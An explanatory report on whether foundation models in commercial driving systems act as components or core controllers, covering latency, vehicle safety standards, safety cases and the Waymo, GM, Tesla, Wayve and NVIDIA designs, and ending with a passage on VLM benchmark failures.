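# Foundation models in commercial driving systems: component or core controller, and how to assess the safety of each

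## Background: how a driving system works and what "safe" means in vehicle engineering

Foundation models are large AI models that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Companies that build cars and driverless taxis use these models in two ways. As a component, the model supplies information or speech, such as a description of an unusual scene, and another part of the system chooses where the vehicle goes. As the core controller, the model outputs the path and speed that the vehicle follows unless something else intervenes. The model's errors affect the vehicle's motion differently in each case, so the evidence of safety has to differ too. Judging that evidence requires some knowledge of how a driving system works and what vehicle engineers mean by "safe".

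### From sensor to brake

A traditional driving system is a chain of separate programs, which Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe in order in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) sense the street. Localization works out where the vehicle is, usually using a detailed map. Perception turns raw signals into objects, so a person stepping out from behind a parked van becomes "pedestrian, eight metres ahead, moving left". Prediction forecasts where everyone in view will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a trajectory, which is the vehicle's path and speed over those seconds, and control converts it into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

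Each stage runs on its own schedule. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes one set-up of Autoware, an open-source driving system, with a 20 ms deadline for localization and timers that start perception every 100 ms and control every 30 ms. Perception is usually the slowest stage, and *VAP* (2024) reports that it takes more than 100 ms. Research systems can be much faster. The one in *Beyond Planning* (2026) takes about 16 ms for perception in a 50 ms cycle. Adding up the stage times understates the total delay because data also has to travel between programs. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports a mean delay of 522 ms from perception to decision on a full-size vehicle running Autoware, of which message passing took 369 ms. That total does not include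 the time the brakes take to act.

What half a second costs is easy to work out. A car at speed *v*, with a delay *τ* before it brakes and a deceleration *a*, needs a distance of

*d = vτ + v²/2a*

to stop. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which generates hidden-pedestrian scenes as training material, uses a delay of 0.5 s and caps braking at 8 m/s². With those values a car at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) travels 3.8 m before it starts to brake and 3.6 m while braking, about 7.4 m in all. At 40 mph the total is about 29 m. The pedestrian moves as well. At the top walking speed in those scenes, 2.8 m/s, a person covers 1.4 m during the delay alone, close to half the width of a lane.

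The 17 mph figure comes from a crash on January 23, 2026, near a school in Santa Monica, California. A driverless Waymo car that had been travelling at that speed struck a nine-year-old who had crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, records minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked to under 6 mph before contact, and that the company's model of a fully attentive human driver gives an impact at about 14 mph. The comparison is Waymo's own, but the formula shows that a short delay is enough to produce such a difference. At a steady 8 m/s², braking a quarter of a second later raises the impact speed from 6 mph to 14 mph.

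Simulations of whole journeys show the same effect. *SWIFT* (2026) added delay to a driving model in closed-loop simulation, where the surrounding traffic reacts to the tested vehicle. The driving score, out of 100, was about 76 with a delay of 100 ms, 50 with 500 ms and 11 with 1,000 ms. At the longest delay, 6 of 660 runs succeeded, against 344 at the shortest. Part of that drop came from less frequent decisions, since at 1,000 ms the model also made only one decision per second. *Beyond Planning* suggests that engineers can recover some of the loss. With a fast control layer that kept correcting between perception updates, the score barely changed as the updates became less frequent. When the same network held its last command between updates instead, the score collapsed at five updates a second. Delay is a direct problem for large models, since the full scene update in *SWIFT* takes 942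 ms, which is too long to wait when someone steps off the kerb.

Processing time also varies with the scene and the computer's other tasks, and Yano and Azumi conclude that nobody can rule out an occasional missed deadline. Vehicles therefore have a fallback, called the minimal-risk maneuver. In the Autoware set-up, the car makes an emergency stop relying on its estimate of its own motion, and a second computer holds copies of the necessary software.

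### The models

A vision-language model (VLM) is a foundation model that takes images and text and produces text, or internal features that other software can use. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes VLMs that answer questions about a street scene and VLMs that detect objects outside any fixed list of categories. Given an image of the parked van, a VLM might output text stating that a school has just let out and that children may cross. A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs driving actions or a trajectory. For the same scene, it might produce a sequence of future positions and speeds that ends in a stop short of the van's front bumper.

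"End-to-end" describes how developers train a system, not its size. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to a learned system whose final training objective is a driving action or trajectory. Such a system may also produce readable intermediate outputs, such as detected objects or a map. An end-to-end system therefore need not contain a foundation model, and a VLM that only comments on the scene does not make a system end-to-end.

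Joint training makes it harder to assure a driving system one module at a time. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* that fixed interfaces between modules let engineers assure and update one module without redoing the whole system, as long as each module performs to its specification. They also think this method is reaching its limits in modular systems, because prediction and planning increasingly feed into each other. Joint training adds to this problem because every part adapts to every other, so a test of one part in isolation proves less.

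Distillation means training a small, fast model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher). It lets developers use what a large model has learned even when that model is too slow to run in the car. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe developers distilling an updated driving model before they send it to the fleet. In some research the teacher also receives information that no real car has, such as the exact state of the simulated world. The student is not guaranteed to match its teacher in rare scenes, so test results for the teacher are weak evidence about the student.

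### Who supervises, and where

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, a driver assistance system steers and brakes while a human driver supervises constantly. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task, and nobody has to supervise while it is active. A Level 3 system may still prompt a person to take over. A Level 4 system must bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself if something fails, but it operates only in certain areas or conditions. A Level 5 system has no such restriction.

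The levels describe how the driver and the system divide the work of driving, and are a poor guide to how well the system drives. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe supervised systems that can drive an entire urban trip while the driver watches, ready to intervene. A car with such a system is at Level 2 no matter how rarely the driver touches the wheel.

What a company has to prove depends on whether a person supervises the software. Driver assistance is assessed together with the driver, who may still brake if the software reacts late to the pedestrian. Part of the evidence must therefore cover whether drivers keep watching and how fast they take over. An ADS has no supervising driver to correct its mistakes, so the evidence has to cover the system's performance and how it handles its own failures. Miles driven under supervision are only partial evidence for an ADS, because whenever a driver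 intervenes, the record doesn't show what the software would have done next.

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which developers designed a system to drive. For example, a California regulatory filing by Waymo includes a statement and map of the ODD that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved on November 21, 2025. The ODD is also a safety tool, because a company can narrow it faster than it can fix software. On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the company responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to restrict all 3,791 affected vehicles at times and places with a raised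 risk of flooding on faster roads. The final remedy was still in development.

### Two ways to be unsafe

In vehicle standards, safety means the absence of unreasonable risk, so a vehicle that meets this definition may still crash. The standards divide hazards by cause, and this division is very important for learned models.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera cable that fails as a pedestrian appears or a memory error that corrupts the brake command. Engineers list the hazardous events that such faults could produce, set a safety goal for each and design measures to meet it. They rate each event by the severity of the possible injuries, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how well the people involved could control the outcome. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from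 A to D, with D requiring the strictest development and testing. Supervision also affects the controllability rating, because if the driver's seat is empty, no driver can intervene. The standard does not cover how well a system performs when nothing is broken.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), abbreviated SOTIF, covers hazards that can arise when nothing has malfunctioned. They come from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in what engineers specified or in how well the system performs, and some condition in the world triggers them. For example, low sun might hide a pedestrian from a camera that is working properly. The car can also behave wrongly when its perception is faultless. Ullrich and colleagues compare a school street and a motorway on which the software detects similar free space ahead. The car may use that space on the motorway, but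 beside the school, children may come out between parked vehicles, so the permitted speed might be too high.

US officials are asking a similar question about Santa Monica. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an investigation into whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, and into the system's intended behaviour there. The flooded road case is similar because the car detected the water and the recall report names no broken part.

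People can be part of an insufficiency too. In Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, a driverless car stopped for a school bus that was loading children and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. The preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) mentions no component failure.

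Most errors of a learned model belong under ISO 21448. When a neural network misses a pedestrian, the hardware and code have usually worked as designed, and the flaw lies in what the network learned from its examples. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that a model trained to imitate human drivers does well in common situations but can perform poorly in rare ones, where examples are sparse. ISO assigns the insufficiencies of AI algorithms to ISO 21448 and names machine learning as a special concern. It concedes that these insufficiencies could be called systematic faults. But ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe, so its usual remedies don't address the problem. For example, a second computer running the same model protects against a processor failure, but it will miss the same pedestrian if given the same images. ISO 26262 still covers some failures of AI systems, such as corrupted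 memory and bugs in the code around the model.

ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI elements in the vehicle and extends ISO 21448 to cover their insufficiencies. It adds a model of how AI errors arise, a method for deriving safety requirements, guidance on managing data, and activities for the period after release. It applies both where AI performs the function and where AI serves as a safety mechanism. The document gives few specific numbers or pass marks because, according to ISO, AI uses vary too widely and change too fast for detailed requirements. It concentrates on machine learning in general and, according to its scope statement, does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks. A company with a VLA in its car therefore has to work out for itself how to apply the framework.

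All three documents are due to change. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 remains current, but Part 8 of the draft third edition went to a twelve-week ballot on October 14, 2026, so that part cannot be published before 2027. The second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* was only a working draft in July 2026. It expressly includes hazards from remote assistance, the sort of exchange that went wrong in Austin. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 and has abandoned two projects for successor parts. Work began in June 2026 on a companion report, which the German standards body DIN lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

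### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO/PAS 8800 asks for something close to it for the AI elements of a vehicle, under the name "assurance argument". The argument has to be specific to the project, because the same model can be acceptable in one vehicle and ODD and unacceptable in another. A real one may run to hundreds of claims. In miniature, for the pedestrian and the van, it could look like this:

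- Claim: within its ODD, the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk to people who step out from behind parked vehicles.
- Argument: wherever something blocks its view of the kerb, the vehicle slows until it can stop within the distance it can see.
- Evidence: measured delays and braking distances, closed-loop simulation across a range of walking speeds, and track tests with a moving dummy.

An assessor can challenge any line of the argument. The claim depends on how well the ODD is defined. The argument fails if the system does not recognise that its view is blocked, or if a child appears closer than the stopping distance it allowed for. If the evidence came from last month's version of the model, someone has to show that it still holds for the version now in the car.

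## What makes a model a component or the core controller

A foundation model is the core controller if the vehicle follows its trajectory by default, and a component if another part of the system chooses the trajectory. The same test applies to a small model distilled from a foundation model. The classification depends on the model's role in a particular vehicle, not on the kind of model. For example, Waymo built a research prototype in which Google's Gemini model generated trajectories, but in its commercial design, a model trained with Gemini only helps interpret the scene.

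In a third use, called off-board, the model never runs in the vehicle. Developers use it to label data, simulate traffic or grade driving while they build the system. NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter VLA, for this work, which includes labeling recorded drives with the reasoning behind the driving. On about 8,000 clips, those labels scored 0.652 for similarity to experts' annotations, so an expert would have written many of them differently. Off-board models can also find rare events in recorded driving. *Scaling world understanding for autonomous systems without equivalent cost scaling* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this essential for risk assessment and for creating tests.

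An off-board model cannot steer the car, but its mistakes can still affect how the car drives. If it repeatedly fails to label pedestrians half hidden by parked vans, the model that runs in the car may learn to ignore them. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover the development of AI elements outside the vehicle, though developers may use it as a reference where no specialised guidance exists. It also gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI.

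### Four tests

Real systems contain several models that pass data to each other. Four questions help to place any one of them:

- Default: whose trajectory does the vehicle follow when nothing intervenes?
- Removal: can the vehicle still drive with the model switched off?
- Override: can anything independent of the model overrule it?
- Specification: does the model's output have a specification that engineers can check without the rest of the system?

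When the four tests give different results, the default test determines whether the model is a component or the core controller, because it is the only one that identifies what chooses the path. The other three show how much harm the model's errors can do and how easily engineers can find them, which affects the safety evidence needed but not the classification.

The removal test often conflicts with the default test. If engineers switch off the pedestrian detector in a traditional modular car, the car has to stop, but the detector is still a component because the planner chooses the path. Conversely, a car might have a simple backup program that can bring it to the kerb if the main model fails, but the main model is still the core controller on every ordinary trip. Spare hardware doesn't change the model's role either. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes an onboard computer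 with two independent halves, either of which can take over if the other develops a fault. This gives the car a second way to drive only if the surviving half runs different driving software.

A core controller with an override is still a core controller, because it still does the driving. How much protection the override adds depends on how independent it is of the model. For example, a run-time checker that gets its list of objects from the model it is checking will approve a path through a pedestrian the model failed to detect.

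The specification test separates outputs that engineers can mark right or wrong from those that require judgement. Engineers can require a pedestrian detector to find every person within, say, 50 metres, and then compare its output with labelled scenes. They can also set some necessary conditions for a trajectory, such as staying on the road and under the speed limit, but a trajectory can meet all of them and still be a bad choice, as on a school street where the legal speed is too fast. Some components fail this test too, such as a VLM that passes on internal features instead of words, because engineers cannot compare those features directly with the scene.

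### Three different questions

People debating self-driving cars often confuse the model's role with how developers train the system, which sensors it has, and whether a human supervises it.

Some end-to-end systems control the vehicle with a small network that is not a foundation model. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes ALVINN, a 1989 network that turned images from a camera and a laser range finder into steering directions through a single hidden layer of 29 units. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a current example, a 68-million-parameter model trained in under a day on one machine with eight processors. In the AlpaSim simulator, it finished ahead of Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, two earlier models in NVIDIA's series, although NVIDIA had 80,000 hours of curated driving data for Alpamayo 1. Conversely, a company could put a VLA in the planning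 stage of a modular system with separately trained perception, and the VLA would be the core controller without end-to-end training.

The choice of sensors is separate from whether a model is a component or the core controller. KE:SAI's model uses only cameras, while ALVINN combined a camera with a laser almost forty years ago. Waymo's latest vehicles combine 13 cameras with lidar and radar. Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* that full autonomy at scale needs all three, because lidar measures shape and distance precisely and radar works through heavy rain and fog. That argument is about how well a system can see, so it applies equally whether the model chooses the path or only describes the scene.

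Supervision doesn't settle the model's role either, since a company can sell the same design as driver assistance and as an ADS. GM plans to do this. Its existing Super Cruise system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. GM (2025) announced an "eyes-off" system for highways, to arrive in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, and *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (St. John and Householder, 2026) reports that the date still stood in October 2026. Tesla already operates both supervised and unsupervised cars. According to ByteByteGo, a software engineering newsletter, its cars cover more than 30 billion miles a year in the United States, almost all with a driver who is responsible for the car, while a much smaller service runs without safety monitors in Austin, Dallas and Houston. Under the override test, a driver who can brake counts as an override.

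### Waymo: a component inside a core controller

Waymo's system is the hardest to classify because it uses a foundation model both as a component and as the core controller. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the three parts of what the company calls the Waymo Foundation Model.

The sensor fusion encoder handles fast reactions. If a child steps out from behind a parked van, the encoder has to be the first part of the system to detect the child. It combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs a list of objects, their meaning, and embeddings, which are internal features that people can't read directly.

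The driving VLM is slower and interprets the meaning of the scene. Waymo trained it using Gemini and fine-tuned it on the company's own driving data and tasks. It takes in camera images. A slide in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) also lists text prompts among the whole model's inputs, and embeddings, rationales and text among the outputs. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead, and the VLM contributes a signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn around. A system that only measures free space could drive on, because the lanes may be physically clear.

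Both feed into the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map, and generates trajectories for the car along with signals that help validate them. The driving VLM is a component because the world decoder turns its signal into a path. Waymo calls the VLM's signals "hints" and says that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space on their own.

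The full-size model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo first adapts it into a large teacher for driving and then distils that into a smaller student, whose structure mirrors the original. (Waymo makes separate teachers and students for simulating traffic and grading driving, which are off-board uses.) In the vehicle, the student generates the trajectories and a separate validation layer checks them. The onboard model as a whole is therefore a core controller, but whether Waymo uses a foundation model as a component or as the core controller depends on which part of the system one classifies.

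#### The argument over "end-to-end"

Waymo does not accept the label "pure end-to-end", which it uses for a network that takes in raw pixels and directly outputs steering commands. It objects that people can't easily see how such a network reaches its decisions. Waymo's own model passes embeddings between its parts but also outputs objects, road layout and other readable information. Software in the car can check a trajectory against this information, and the simulator and grading models use it too. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) presents Waymo as having tried the tools that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi rely on and found the safeguards insufficient.

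The journalist Timothy Lee reached a different view in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, after reading Waymo's papers and interviewing its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov. He notes that during training, error signals pass from the world decoder back into the other two parts, so each learns whatever helps the car drive well. Waymo's account confirms this. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo also uses "end-to-end" to describe the training method, which can apply to a system with modules. By that definition, Waymo's model is end-to-end. Lee and Waymo mostly disagree because they use the term differently. Waymo is denying that its network is one unreadable block, while Lee is saying that Waymo trains the parts together.

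Lee may understate how much Waymo's model differs from those of Tesla and Wayve. He argues that without the sensor fusion encoder, it would look very much like theirs. But the encoder produces the list of objects, which, as Lee himself explains, lets engineers who know what was in a scene test whether the system found everything. Without the encoder, they would lose a good deal of the safety evidence. The list does not make the encoder fully transparent, however. Lee suspects that Waymo represents each object with a vector whose contents the network has learned for itself. If so, a test can confirm that the system found a pedestrian but not show what else it recorded about them.

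EMMA, Waymo's prototype built on Gemini, supports the company's case for keeping the parts separate. EMMA mapped camera data directly to trajectories, which made it a core controller. It handled complex scenes well, but Waymo's researchers reported that it had poor spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power. Dolgov told Lee that a single-block design is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. This is one company's experience with one generation of models, and Tesla and Wayve are betting that larger networks with simpler designs will win. Lee noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram and wondered whether it does a similar job to Waymo's encoder, but he found no details of how it works.

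Waymo states that the system makes its driving decisions entirely onboard, and the mirrored structure suggests that a small version of the VLM runs in the car. The company has not disclosed three facts that would matter for a safety assessment: how often that model runs, what the world decoder does when a hint arrives late, and whether the car can keep driving without the model. Outsiders therefore cannot apply the removal test to the VLM, the part that is most obviously a foundation model.

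### When the planner nearly always follows the hint

A VLM shown as a component in the system diagram may still make the important decision. If a planner follows 99% of the VLM's hints, the VLM may be in control, but the planner could still be a useful filter, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell.

A planner might receive 10,000 hints, 100 of them wrong, and reject 100. If it rejects exactly the wrong ones, no wrong hint affects the car. If it rejects hints at random, it catches one wrong hint on average and follows the other 99. The planner follows 99% of all hints in both cases. To tell the cases apart, engineers have to deliberately give the planner wrong hints and measure how often it follows them.

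The default test still gives a clear answer if one looks at what the hint contains. If the hint is "Vehicle on fire ahead", the planner must still choose whether to stop, turn or reroute, and find a safe path, so the VLM is a component even if the planner responds every time. If the hint is a series of positions and speeds, and the planner only smooths the curve, the vehicle is following the VLM's trajectory and the VLM is the core controller.

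A wrong hint can be dangerous even when the model that gives it is only a component. *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* (Snyder, 2026) gives the example of a police officer whose hand gesture overrides a red light. If a VLM reports this gesture when the officer is really waving at somebody else, the planner can still avoid a car that it sees crossing the junction, but it may have no other way to check whether the officer gave it permission to enter. A false report of a fire usually causes only a detour, so hints that permit the car to do something risky need stronger evidence than hints that make it more careful.

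### GM's compound AI, and teachers that stay behind

GM's design resembles Waymo's but makes the foundation model less visible. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026) presents GM's design as a middle way between modular systems, which engineers can inspect but which adapt poorly to new places, and pure end-to-end systems, which improve with more data but are hard to validate. Agarwal also concludes that putting guardrails around an end-to-end model makes it safer without making its decisions easier to understand.

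In compound AI, shared encoders combine the sensor data, and perception decoders turn the result into readable tracks of moving objects and a map. A learned trajectory generator uses both these outputs and the encoders' embeddings, so it isn't limited to what the decoders output. Guardrails then enforce physics, drivable space and safety margins on the trajectory. GM trains the encoders and the trajectory generator together, so the design is end-to-end in Anguelov's sense.

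The vehicle follows the trajectory generator by default. Whether that makes it a core controller in the sense used here depends on where the generator's abilities came from, and GM leaves this open. Agarwal writes that training *can* use foundation models and VLMs, including for distillation, while the structure in the vehicle stays the same. There are several ways to do that, with different results:

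- If GM starts from a foundation model's encoder and adapts it to driving, the adapted model is a core controller.
- If the onboard model learns to imitate trajectories from a VLA, it is a core controller by distillation.
- If a VLM only labels objects in the training data, and the onboard model learns to drive from human examples, the VLM is in off-board use. The onboard model still controls the car, but it is not a foundation model or a copy of one.

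Distillation alone does not determine whether a model is a component or the core controller, because the teacher can be almost anything. Snyder describes one GM teacher that learned by trial and error in "Boxworld", a simplified simulation with positions and speeds but no realistic images. It then guides a student that receives realistic sensor data, and half an hour of this teaching can replace 12 hours of the student's own trial and error. The teacher never runs in the car and is not a foundation model, at least as Snyder describes it, so copying it is not enough to make the student a core controller in this sense.

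Suppose the teacher is a VLM fine-tuned to drive, and only its small student goes into the vehicle. The VLM is in off-board use, and the student is the core controller. The removal test is useless for the VLM because the car already drives without it. All four tests and the evidence therefore have to be about the student. A teacher may recognise a burning vehicle and explain correctly why it is turning around, while the student has only learned to slow down near smoke, and on most test drives nobody would see the difference.

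GM is also developing what Snyder calls a "Dual Frequency VLA", which would bring the large model into the car. The large model runs at a low frequency and makes semantic decisions, such as whether an object in the road is a branch or a cinder block. A smaller, faster model handles steering and braking. By the default test, the large model is a component, although GM calls the pair a VLA. GM has not disclosed whether the small model can reject the large model's decisions, or what happens before a decision arrives.

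As Agarwal describes it, Compound AI is meant to be the single system from which GM distills every product, from basic driver assistance to driverless personal cars, each with different capabilities, ODDs and validation standards. Because each product is distilled separately, evidence about one does not automatically apply to another.

### How the UN divides the uses

An informal working group on AI that reports to WP.29, the UN forum for international vehicle regulations, is developing its own classification. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the group's June 2026 draft divides AI driving functions into perception, planning and motion control, and end-to-end systems. The draft also covers functions outside driving, such as assessing the driver and monitoring occupants. The accompanying list, UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adds monitoring of vehicle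 components and gives lower priority to AI in periodic inspections and cybersecurity.

The UN categories sort AI by function, so they only partly match the division into component and core controller. They also cover machine learning in general, not just foundation models. A perception model is a component, and an end-to-end system built on a foundation model is a core controller. The "planning and motion control" category contains both, because a planning model chooses the trajectory, while a motion control model only converts it into steering commands. Waymo's driving VLM has no obvious place in the list, since it interprets the scene and also influences the car's route. A regulator who knows only the UN category would still have to ask which other parts of the system act on the model's output before it reaches the brakes.

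The group may still come closer to asking that. At its June meeting it limited the main list to driving functions, and a July UNECE paper proposed that the document distinguish modes of AI use. The late-August version moved the examples to an annex. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of that annex lists perception, planning, motion control, driver assessment and vehicle monitoring, but does not mention end-to-end systems separately. A newer text, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes AI used to create a vehicle system, AI that performs or supports the system's operation, and AI that supports it after release. That would recognise off-board use. None of this is final, and the formal document is due in June 2027.

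### The systems side by side

The table applies the four tests to the commercial systems above. "Not disclosed" means the point is unclear from the maker's accounts discussed here. For Tesla and Wayve, the entries under the default test are based on Lee's reporting.

| System | Default: whose trajectory? | Removal: drives without it? | Override: anything independent? | Specification: output checkable alone? | Use |
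|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driving VLM | The world decoder's | Not disclosed | Validation layer checks the resulting trajectory | In part: text, but not embeddings | Component |
| Waymo, whole onboard model | Its own | Not disclosed | Validation layer | In part: objects, but not the choice of path | Core controller |
| GM, compound AI | The learned trajectory generator's | Not disclosed | Guardrails; their independence is not disclosed | In part: tracks and map, but not the choice of path | Core controller if GM built or distilled it from a foundation model; not disclosed |
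| GM, large model in the Dual Frequency VLA (in development) | The small model's | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | In part: what an object is | Component |
| Wayve, driving model | Its own | Not disclosed | "Safety expert sub-system"; its role is not disclosed | Not disclosed | Core controller |
| Tesla, driving model | Its own | Not disclosed | The driver, where there is one; software checks not disclosed | Not disclosed | Core controller |
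| NVIDIA, Alpamayo 2 Super as a development tool | Not applicable | Yes, it is never on board | Not applicable | In part: labels, against experts' annotations | Off-board |

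## Foundation models as components: scene interpretation and communication

A foundation model used as a component either interprets the scene for the planner or handles verbal communication between the vehicle and people such as passengers, police officers and remote staff. Its mistakes cause harm only if the planner or a person acts on them, so its safety depends on how often it is wrong and on how the planner or person responds.

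### How a slow model advises a fast planner

Suppose a car approaches a junction at 25 mph with a green light, and a police officer in the junction raises a palm to hold traffic back for an ambulance. The planner updates the trajectory several times a second, but its input from perception includes only a green light and a stationary pedestrian ahead. A VLM could identify the pedestrian as an officer whose signal overrides the light. Waymo gives interpreting an officer's hand signals at a crash site as an example use of its driving VLM.

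To use that information, engineers have to decide when to query the VLM, what form its answer takes, how old an answer may be and how much weight the planner gives it.

The simplest schedule is a fixed interval, but no single interval suits every situation. Ang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ASSCG*, tested 14 types of difficult scenario, querying a language model at every frame, at intervals of up to 100 frames, or never. The car drove best with a query at every frame in some types, with one query every 50 frames in others, and without the language model in one. The team then trained a small gate that chooses at each frame whether to request new advice, reuse the old advice or ignore it. The gate raised the driving score by 2.28 points to 67.28 and cut the average delay by about 60%. However, it relies on the fast system's representation of the scene, so if perception has recorded the officer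 as an ordinary pedestrian, the gate may not request new advice.

The VLM's answer can take several forms. A label such as "officer, stop" is easy to log and to check against the scene. *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) draws the planner's candidate trajectories on the camera image, numbers them, and has the VLM pick one. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), the fast part of the system reads the large model's stored internal features, which can carry more detail than a label but are harder to check. A VLM can also return a trajectory for another program to refine, as in *DriveVLM* (2024), though that can make the VLM the core controller.

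Foundation models take time to answer, so every answer describes a past moment. *DriveVLM* reports that a model with fewer than 4 billion parameters took an average of 410 ms per answer on a car's own processor. *ParkSense* (2026) estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model would take many seconds to write about 100 words on similar hardware. Data-centre chips are faster, but *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025) found that one model took ten times as long as another on such chips. In the same study, storing the slower model's numbers at lower precision to lighten it increased its delay to 2.2 s with 8-bit numbers and 11.7 s with 4-bit numbers. The table shows how far the car approaching the officer would travel during these delays.

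| Model and hardware | Time per answer | Distance travelled at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| NVILA, data-centre chip (*Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*) | 80 ms | 0.9 m |
| *DriveVLM*, car processor | 410 ms | 4.6 m |
| LLaVA-7B, data-centre chip (*Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*) | 851 ms | 9.5 m |
| General-purpose VLMs queried by a robot (Peng and colleagues) | 1–3 s | 11–34 m |
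| 7-billion-parameter VLM, car processor, estimate (*ParkSense*) | 6–12 s | 67–134 m |

*AutoMoT* (2026) reused scene understanding that was up to a second old, and the time per step fell from 117 ms to 37 ms with only a minor effect on planning quality. But that result is for driving in general, and an officer directing traffic can change a signal completely in less than a second.

Peng and colleagues give a simple rule for how much an ageing answer should count. At each update, the planner scores its current candidate trajectories and adds a bonus to those that resemble the VLM's earlier choice:

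*new score = planner's score + λ · e^(−t/T) · similarity*

Here *t* is the age of the answer, λ sets how strongly the VLM can influence the choice, and *T*, typically 3 to 5 s, sets how quickly that influence fades. With *T* at 4 s, an answer keeps 61% of its weight after two seconds and 14% after eight. This gradual fading suits advice such as "stay on the pavement", which remains valid for a while. But if the officer lowers the palm and waves the car on, or does the reverse, the old answer is immediately wrong and still has most of its influence. For signals like these, engineers need a rule that cancels the answer when the officer moves.

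Peng and colleagues tested the idea on delivery-style robots that drive on pavements. In about 2,000 difficult scenes, the planner's first choice was on average 1.64 m from the path a human operator took, and the best VLM's choice was 1.16 m away. In routine scenes, the VLM made worse choices than the planner. A 7-billion-parameter VLM was worse than the planner even in the difficult scenes, with an average error of 2.27 m. Cars have room only for small models, so results from a large model in a data centre may not apply to them.

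The team describes any choice the VLM makes as safe by construction, because the planner has already checked every candidate for collisions. But that check covers only obstacles the planner has data on. Driving through the junction on green could pass the check even though it would put the car in the ambulance's way.

### How the interpretation can fail

At the junction, the VLM could fail in at least five ways:

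- It reports an officer who isn't there, perhaps a construction worker in a similar jacket, and the car brakes for no reason.
- It misses the officer, and the car follows the green light.
- It sees the officer but misjudges the distance, so the planner applies the signal to the wrong junction or lane.
- It answers correctly after the car has passed the point where it could stop comfortably.
- It reports that the car may proceed because green lights usually mean "go", without using what the image shows of the officer.

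Wu and colleagues link sudden braking and swerving to models that report nonexistent objects or misread signs. In simulation, Ang and colleagues found stretches where driving got worse when the language model gave advice, usually because it misjudged distances, reported nonexistent objects where the view was blocked, or misunderstood local rules. In one simulated drive along a straight road, a car that took new advice at every frame collided, while a car that asked for advice only three times avoided the collision.

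Answers based on language patterns rather than the image are the hardest of these failures to catch. They are often right, since most green lights do mean "go", so ordinary accuracy tests give the model credit for them.

### What tests of driving VLMs have found

One way to check whether a VLM is using the image to answer a question is to take the image away. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions and answers about driving scenes. It tested 12 VLMs with clear images, with 15 kinds of degraded image (such as fog, darkness or a failed camera) and with no image. On multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects were moving, GPT-4o was right 59.0% of the time with the image and 59.5% with a black picture. Random guessing would give about 33%. The model could do better than chance without the image because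 the questions named the camera and the object's position in the picture, and because most traffic goes straight ahead.

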